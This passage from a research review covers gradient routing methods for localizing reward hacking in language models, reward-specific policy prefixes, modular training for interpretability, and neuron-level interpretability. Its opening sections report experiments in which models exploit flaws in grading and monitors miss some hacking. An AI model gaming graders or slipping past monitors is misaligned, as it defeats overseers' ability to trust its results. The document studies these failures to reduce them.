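Ward and colleagues trained their largest model, which had 32 billion parameters, with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The training data were recorded sessions of stronger language models working on programming tasks. Half of the sessions contained hacking. A random fifth of those were labeled and updated only the removable set. Nearly all the other sessions updated both sets, although about 44% of them also contained hacking.

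The researchers then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to exploit flaws in the grading. After removal, the model hacked in none of them. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked in about 30%, and the version without routing hacked in about 80%. The routed model produced as many correct solutions as the model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without the prompt, most methods hacked in fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT did.

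Each result comes from a single training run, and random labels are easier to work with than a monitor's blind spot. Ward and colleagues add that developers may not want a model that ignores an explicit instruction. They treat the result only as evidence that the method can remove a tendency.

The supervised test also helps narrow down why GRAFT works. In reinforcement learning, a model that already earns reward through detected hacking is under less pressure to discover other kinds, but this can't explain the supervised result, where the examples were fixed. The removable set may also make undetected hacking so likely that examples of it barely change the kept set. If so, training the removable set first on labelled examples, freezing it, and then training the kept set on the rest should also work, but GRAFT did better than this in the supervised test. Absorption might account for the difference,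 but in exploratory experiments the gradients did not separate between the two sets as clearly as Shilov and colleagues found in pretraining.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) say in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that their evidence is limited to small models and simple monitors. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments followed fixed rules, whereas a developer might use another language model. The researchers also chose environments in which penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice.

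Monitors can also flag harmless behaviour. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* (2026) notes that earlier work on gradient routing varied the number of missing labels but not the number of false ones. The post tests routing without labelled examples, using a direction in the model's internal activity to recognise hacking. This worked in a toy environment, though with confounding factors, and did not work in realistic ones.

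### Several rewards in one language model

GRAFT separates flagged behaviour from unflagged behaviour, not one reward term from another. In one of the small environments, an answer earned 1 point for being correct and 0.1 for each of certain filler words. If a correct answer contained one such word and the monitor flagged it, all 1.1 points trained the removable set, and the kept set learned nothing from it. Routing by reward term would send the 1 point to the kept set and the 0.1 to the removable set.

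Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, came closer to this with language models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Their rewards include correctness, format and length of reasoning. Each reward trains its own prefix, a short series of learned numbers that the model receives along with the prompt, so one shared model can act as several policies. A further prefix learns to produce responses that do badly on any of the rewards. To choose the next token, the system combines the scores that the policies give it:

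z = Σₖ αₖzₖ − γz₋.

Here zₖ is the score from the policy for reward k, z₋ is the score from the policy that learned to fail, and the weights satisfy Σαₖ − γ = 1. A developer can change the weights after training. In a test of tool use, each of three measures was highest when its own reward had a weight of 0.55 and the other two rewards had weights of 0.25 each.

On science questions, one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 62.7 overall, against 45.0 for the best method that merged the rewards. Most of the gain came from following the required format. With 3 billion parameters, the scores were 69.3 and 68.7. Replacing the separate policies with a shared one, while keeping the policy that learned to fail, lowered correctness on the tool-use test from 36.2% to 34.4%.

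But each reward changed the entire shared model as well as its own prefix. In the 2025 proposal's terms, the masks for the different rewards overlap almost completely. Liang and colleagues blocked only the updates from the policy that learned to fail. The prefixes give developers some control over the model's behaviour, but much of what the model learned from each reward may be in parameters that all the rewards trained. The researchers did not delete a prefix to see whether the model would stop pursuing the corresponding reward.

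*Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the updates more strictly. The original model stays frozen, and each of six training objectives updates its own LoRA adapter and a shared one. But these objectives are supervised tasks, not reward terms.

One direct test would be to train a large model with two rewards, each routed to a different part of the model, then delete one part and check whether the behaviour its reward trained disappears while the other behaviour is unaffected. Retraining the model on the first reward would then show how quickly the lost behaviour returns. Nobody appears to have run this test on a large language model.

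## Whether induced modules make networks easier to understand

The hope that modules will make networks easier to understand combines three claims: modular networks have smaller parts to study, those parts match concepts people already have, and explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the whole.

The claim about size is the easiest to test. Researchers can compare how many weights an ability needs in a modular network and in a non-modular one. The two networks should be equally accurate and equally sparse, because any network is easier to study when it has fewer weights.

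To show that a part matches a concept, researchers have to intervene on the part, for instance by ablation, and the match should hold on inputs that were not used to name the part. To show that the parts explain the whole network, someone who knows only what each part does and how the parts connect should be able to predict the network's response to a new input. In the two-digit task, knowing that one part outputs 3, another outputs 5 and a third adds them is enough to predict that the network will output 8.

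### Penalising long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, adapted the connection cost from simulated evolution to gradient descent. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every unit a position and adds a penalty to the loss:

λ( Σ d|w| + y* Σ |b| ), with d = A|Δx| + y*.

Here w is a weight, b a bias, Δx the sideways distance between the two units that the weight connects (as a fraction of the layer's width), and y* the distance between layers. With A = 2 and y* = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.05 to the penalty if the units line up and 0.45 if they are 0.4 apart. With A = 0, position has no effect, and the method becomes an ordinary penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

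Gradient descent can leave an important unit far from the units it is strongly connected to. About every 200 steps, the program therefore tries swapping strongly connected units with others in the same layer, and keeps the swaps that reduce the penalty on connection length. Each unit keeps its weights when it moves, so the network's output stays the same.

When one output depended only on x₁ and x₃ and another only on x₂ and x₄, the network split into two separate parts. When the task was to compute √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), the third layer had a single active unit, whose activity closely followed the sum under the root. Some parts were small enough to write out as formulas. One part approximates x² as 1.84σ(1.53x) − 1.33x, where σ(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the function each unit applies. For x = 0.5, this gives 0.30, while the exact value is 0.25.

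On one task, an ordinary penalty on absolute weights produced a sparse network without separate parts, and its error was higher. So sparsity alone did not produce the modules on that task. The method lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.5% to 98.0%. On three formula tasks, the errors stayed small but grew by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11.

These networks were tiny, and each experiment took at most two hours on an ordinary processor. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the method works at larger scales. Random changes of about a millionth in the initial weights also noticeably altered the final wiring, so a detailed explanation of one network may not apply to another.

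### Modules that work only together

One of these experiments is directly relevant to whether explanations of a network's parts can be combined to explain the whole. A network trained to add two numbers modulo 59 developed three parallel modules. Two of them arranged the numbers in circles, and the third arranged them in a bow tie shape. The network was 100% accurate with all three modules, but removing one lowered accuracy to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on which was removed.

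Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters, but it seems more likely that each module gives partial evidence than that each is reliable alone. If each were reliable alone, the two left after removing one would still usually agree on the right answer. Suppose a module places the 59 numbers evenly around a circle and scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the right one. The right answer scores 1, but its two neighbours score 0.994, so a small error can change the result. If another module places the numbers in a different order, the right answer has different neighbours, and adding the two modules' scores widens its lead. An explanation of the network therefore has to include how far the right answer leads and how the scores combine, as well as how each module arranges the numbers.

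Another network, trained to combine the 24 ways of reordering four objects, represented them with nine active units. One unit distinguished even from odd reorderings, and others corresponded to groupings called subgroups and cosets. These units match human concepts, but only someone who knew group theory would have recognised them.

### Modules for directions of movement

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* applied a similar penalty to reinforcement-learning agents, then used a program to find the modules and tested them with interventions. The agents moved around small grids. In one task they had to reach the correct one of two keys, and in another they had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. A third task added another dimension to the obstacle course. Each policy network had two hidden layers of 32 units.

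The penalty grows with the logarithm of each connection's cost. Ignoring distance, two weights of 1 add 2 ln 2 = 1.39 to the penalty, while one weight of 2 adds ln 3 = 1.10, so training favours a few strong connections. The researchers then deleted the weakest weights and trained the network further without the penalty.

A standard program that searches for the division with the highest Q tended to split modules between layers. The researchers therefore merged neighbouring groups whenever this raised the sum of isolation and agreement. Isolation is the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside it, and agreement measures how well groups based on weights match groups based on correlated activity. As the penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.15, average isolation rose from 0.78 to 0.95 and agreement from 0.24 to 0.83, where an agreement of 1 means identical groups.

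Each module controlled movement along one axis. To test this, the researchers disabled one module at a time by setting its parameters to −50.

| Agent | Module disabled | Share of moves along that axis | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys, strong penalty | Up/down | 51% → 2% | 94% → 35% |
| Keys, strong penalty | Left/right | 49% → 3% | 94% → 39% |
| Keys, weak penalty | Up/down | 50% → 5% | 99% → 40% |
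| Keys, weak penalty | Left/right | 50% → 28% | 99% → 16% |
| Obstacles in three dimensions | Forward/backward | 36% → 6% | 77% → 40% |
| Obstacles in three dimensions | Left/right | 43% → 6% | 77% → 45% |
| Obstacles in three dimensions | Up/down | 21% → 6% | 77% → 53% |

Reversing the signs of a module's parameters did more harm than disabling it. In the strongly penalised key agent, vertical moves that ended an episode originally succeeded 37 times for every failure. The ratio of successes to failures was 9 to 1 with the vertical module disabled and 1 to 103 with its signs reversed. The module therefore helped the agent choose correctly between up and down, rather than only making vertical moves more common.

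It is less clear whether the other modules kept working normally. The researchers conclude that they still made good decisions, because disabling a module in the obstacle tasks did not raise the share of moves that ended in failure. But that share may be low simply because an agent that can hardly move along one axis makes many more moves, many of them harmless. With the forward/backward module disabled, the average episode in the table's obstacle task grew from under 3 moves to about 25, and the share of episodes that failed rose from 23% to 60%.

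At the penalty where modules first appeared, success fell by about 12% in the obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task. The networks also had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty, so some of the gain in clarity came from their smaller size. At higher penalties, the obstacle agents relied less and less on the obstacles' positions, until they used only the goal's position. This shows that a network can look clearer because it has stopped doing part of its task. Beyond a certain point, both performance and sparsity collapsed.

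In the video game Pong, the method produced just one module. A network with 37 parameters, compared with 435 without the penalty, still won every game. Its wiring showed that it depended strongly on the position of the opponent's paddle, which always followed the ball, so the agent might have failed against a different opponent. An earlier study had already found this flaw. When the researchers removed that input, they could still train agents that won every game. The simpler network exposed a real problem, but its simplicity came from sparsity and involved no division into modules.

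### Clusters chosen before training

A trainer can also fix the groups of units in advance and penalise the connections between them. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, reported that this training gave an image classifier smaller, more separate circuits for different labels. They withdrew the paper in July 2025.

Meanwhile, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, extended the method to small transformers and language models. They define clusterability as

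C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights),

and train the network to increase C while lowering its ordinary loss. Because the formula squares the weights, one link of strength 2 between clusters counts as 4, while four links of strength 0.5 together count as only 1. Many weak links can therefore remain.

The researchers used an algorithm to divide an ordinary classifier into two clusters and got a C of about 0.6, where random clusters would give 0.5. With the added training, a one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly, and its C was close to 1. To measure circuit size, the researchers removed every connection that an image classifier did not need for a given label. The remaining circuits had on average 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the clustered one.

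They also tested each of four clusters alone. One could recognise deer without the others, and the network failed on deer when that cluster was off. Another did the same for trucks. The cluster for ships also helped with airplanes and birds. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that this was because all three have a pointed front. These results are evidence for the training only if ordinary networks specialise less. In a July 2025 revision, Golechha and colleagues reported that clustered models formed smaller circuits but did not specialise more by task.

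They also argue that separate clusters have far fewer internal states to study. For example, eight on/off units have 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns, while two groups of four have 16 each, or 32 in total. This saving applies when researchers study the groups separately. A later layer that takes input from both groups can still receive 16 × 16 = 256 combinations, so explaining the whole network may be no easier.

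### What a module can leave unexplained

Finding out what a module does doesn't explain how it does it. The deer experiment shows which cluster the classifier needs, but not how that cluster distinguishes a deer from a horse. With removable modules, the trainer assigns each module's subject but still has to discover the computation inside. This is harder in larger networks, since even the quarter of EMO's experts that is enough for one subject contains billions of parameters.

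The division may also not match the concept a researcher cares about. Experts for topics such as health or politics are little help to someone who wants to know when a model flatters its users, because flattery can occur in conversations about any subject.

Some features are also useful to several modules. In the key task, both movement modules used the identity of the target key at every penalty strength, since the correct direction depended on it. The key's identity was an input, so sharing it was easy. If the network had needed to compute it, strict separation would have required two copies of the computation, and researchers would have had more to study.

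### Neurons that may already be readable

In late 2026, several researchers argued that ordinary networks already have understandable parts, much smaller than induced modules. Many had believed that a typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping the concepts' representations. Researchers therefore often trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activity as a longer list of features.

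In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as those features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects.

In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further, estimating that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures seem to have grown out of a single concept. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". The percentages depend on how much weak activity the researcher includes and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the argument a working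 hypothesis.

Cammarata also found that single neurons were about as easy to understand in mixture-of-experts models as in ordinary ones, which suggests that built-in modules make little difference at that level.

Work at Anthropic points to the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, when the model has to name the writer of the fourth Gospel and when it has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to that fact.

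These results weaken one reason for inducing modules, because researchers may be able to find small, meaningful parts without changing the training. But they provide little evidence about larger modules. Neurons whose functions are easy to interpret don't necessarily form groups with few connections between them, and a fact that depends on many neurons may be hard to remove without affecting other knowledge.

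A list of readable neurons also doesn't explain how they work together. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in a mixture-of-experts model. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with a simulation based on the description, they recovered 73% of the performance that a replacement could restore. These tests covered one neuron at a time, and errors could build up across a circuit. If 100 descriptions were each right 95% of the time, independently, all 100 would be right at once only 0.6% of the time, although a network might still work despite many of the errors.

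The number of neurons needed per token also grows with model size. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts for each token, and the loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models with the same limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

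Modules could make these interactions easier to study. A circuit of 100 readable neurons has 4,950 pairs that might interact. Dividing the neurons into ten groups of ten leaves only 450 pairs within groups, plus any links between groups. This helps only if the links between groups are few and simple, which we can't determine from descriptions of single neurons.

The stricter test is whether such explanations predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that the field originally hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone observed it. High accuracy on ordinary text is weak evidence that an explanation can do this. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain whole networks through their components, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that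 the team now concentrates on more immediate safety work, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

Partial explanations can already help with such work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead. Researchers could analyse a network with a deleted module in a similar way, to see whether neurons elsewhere still carry what the module was meant to hold.
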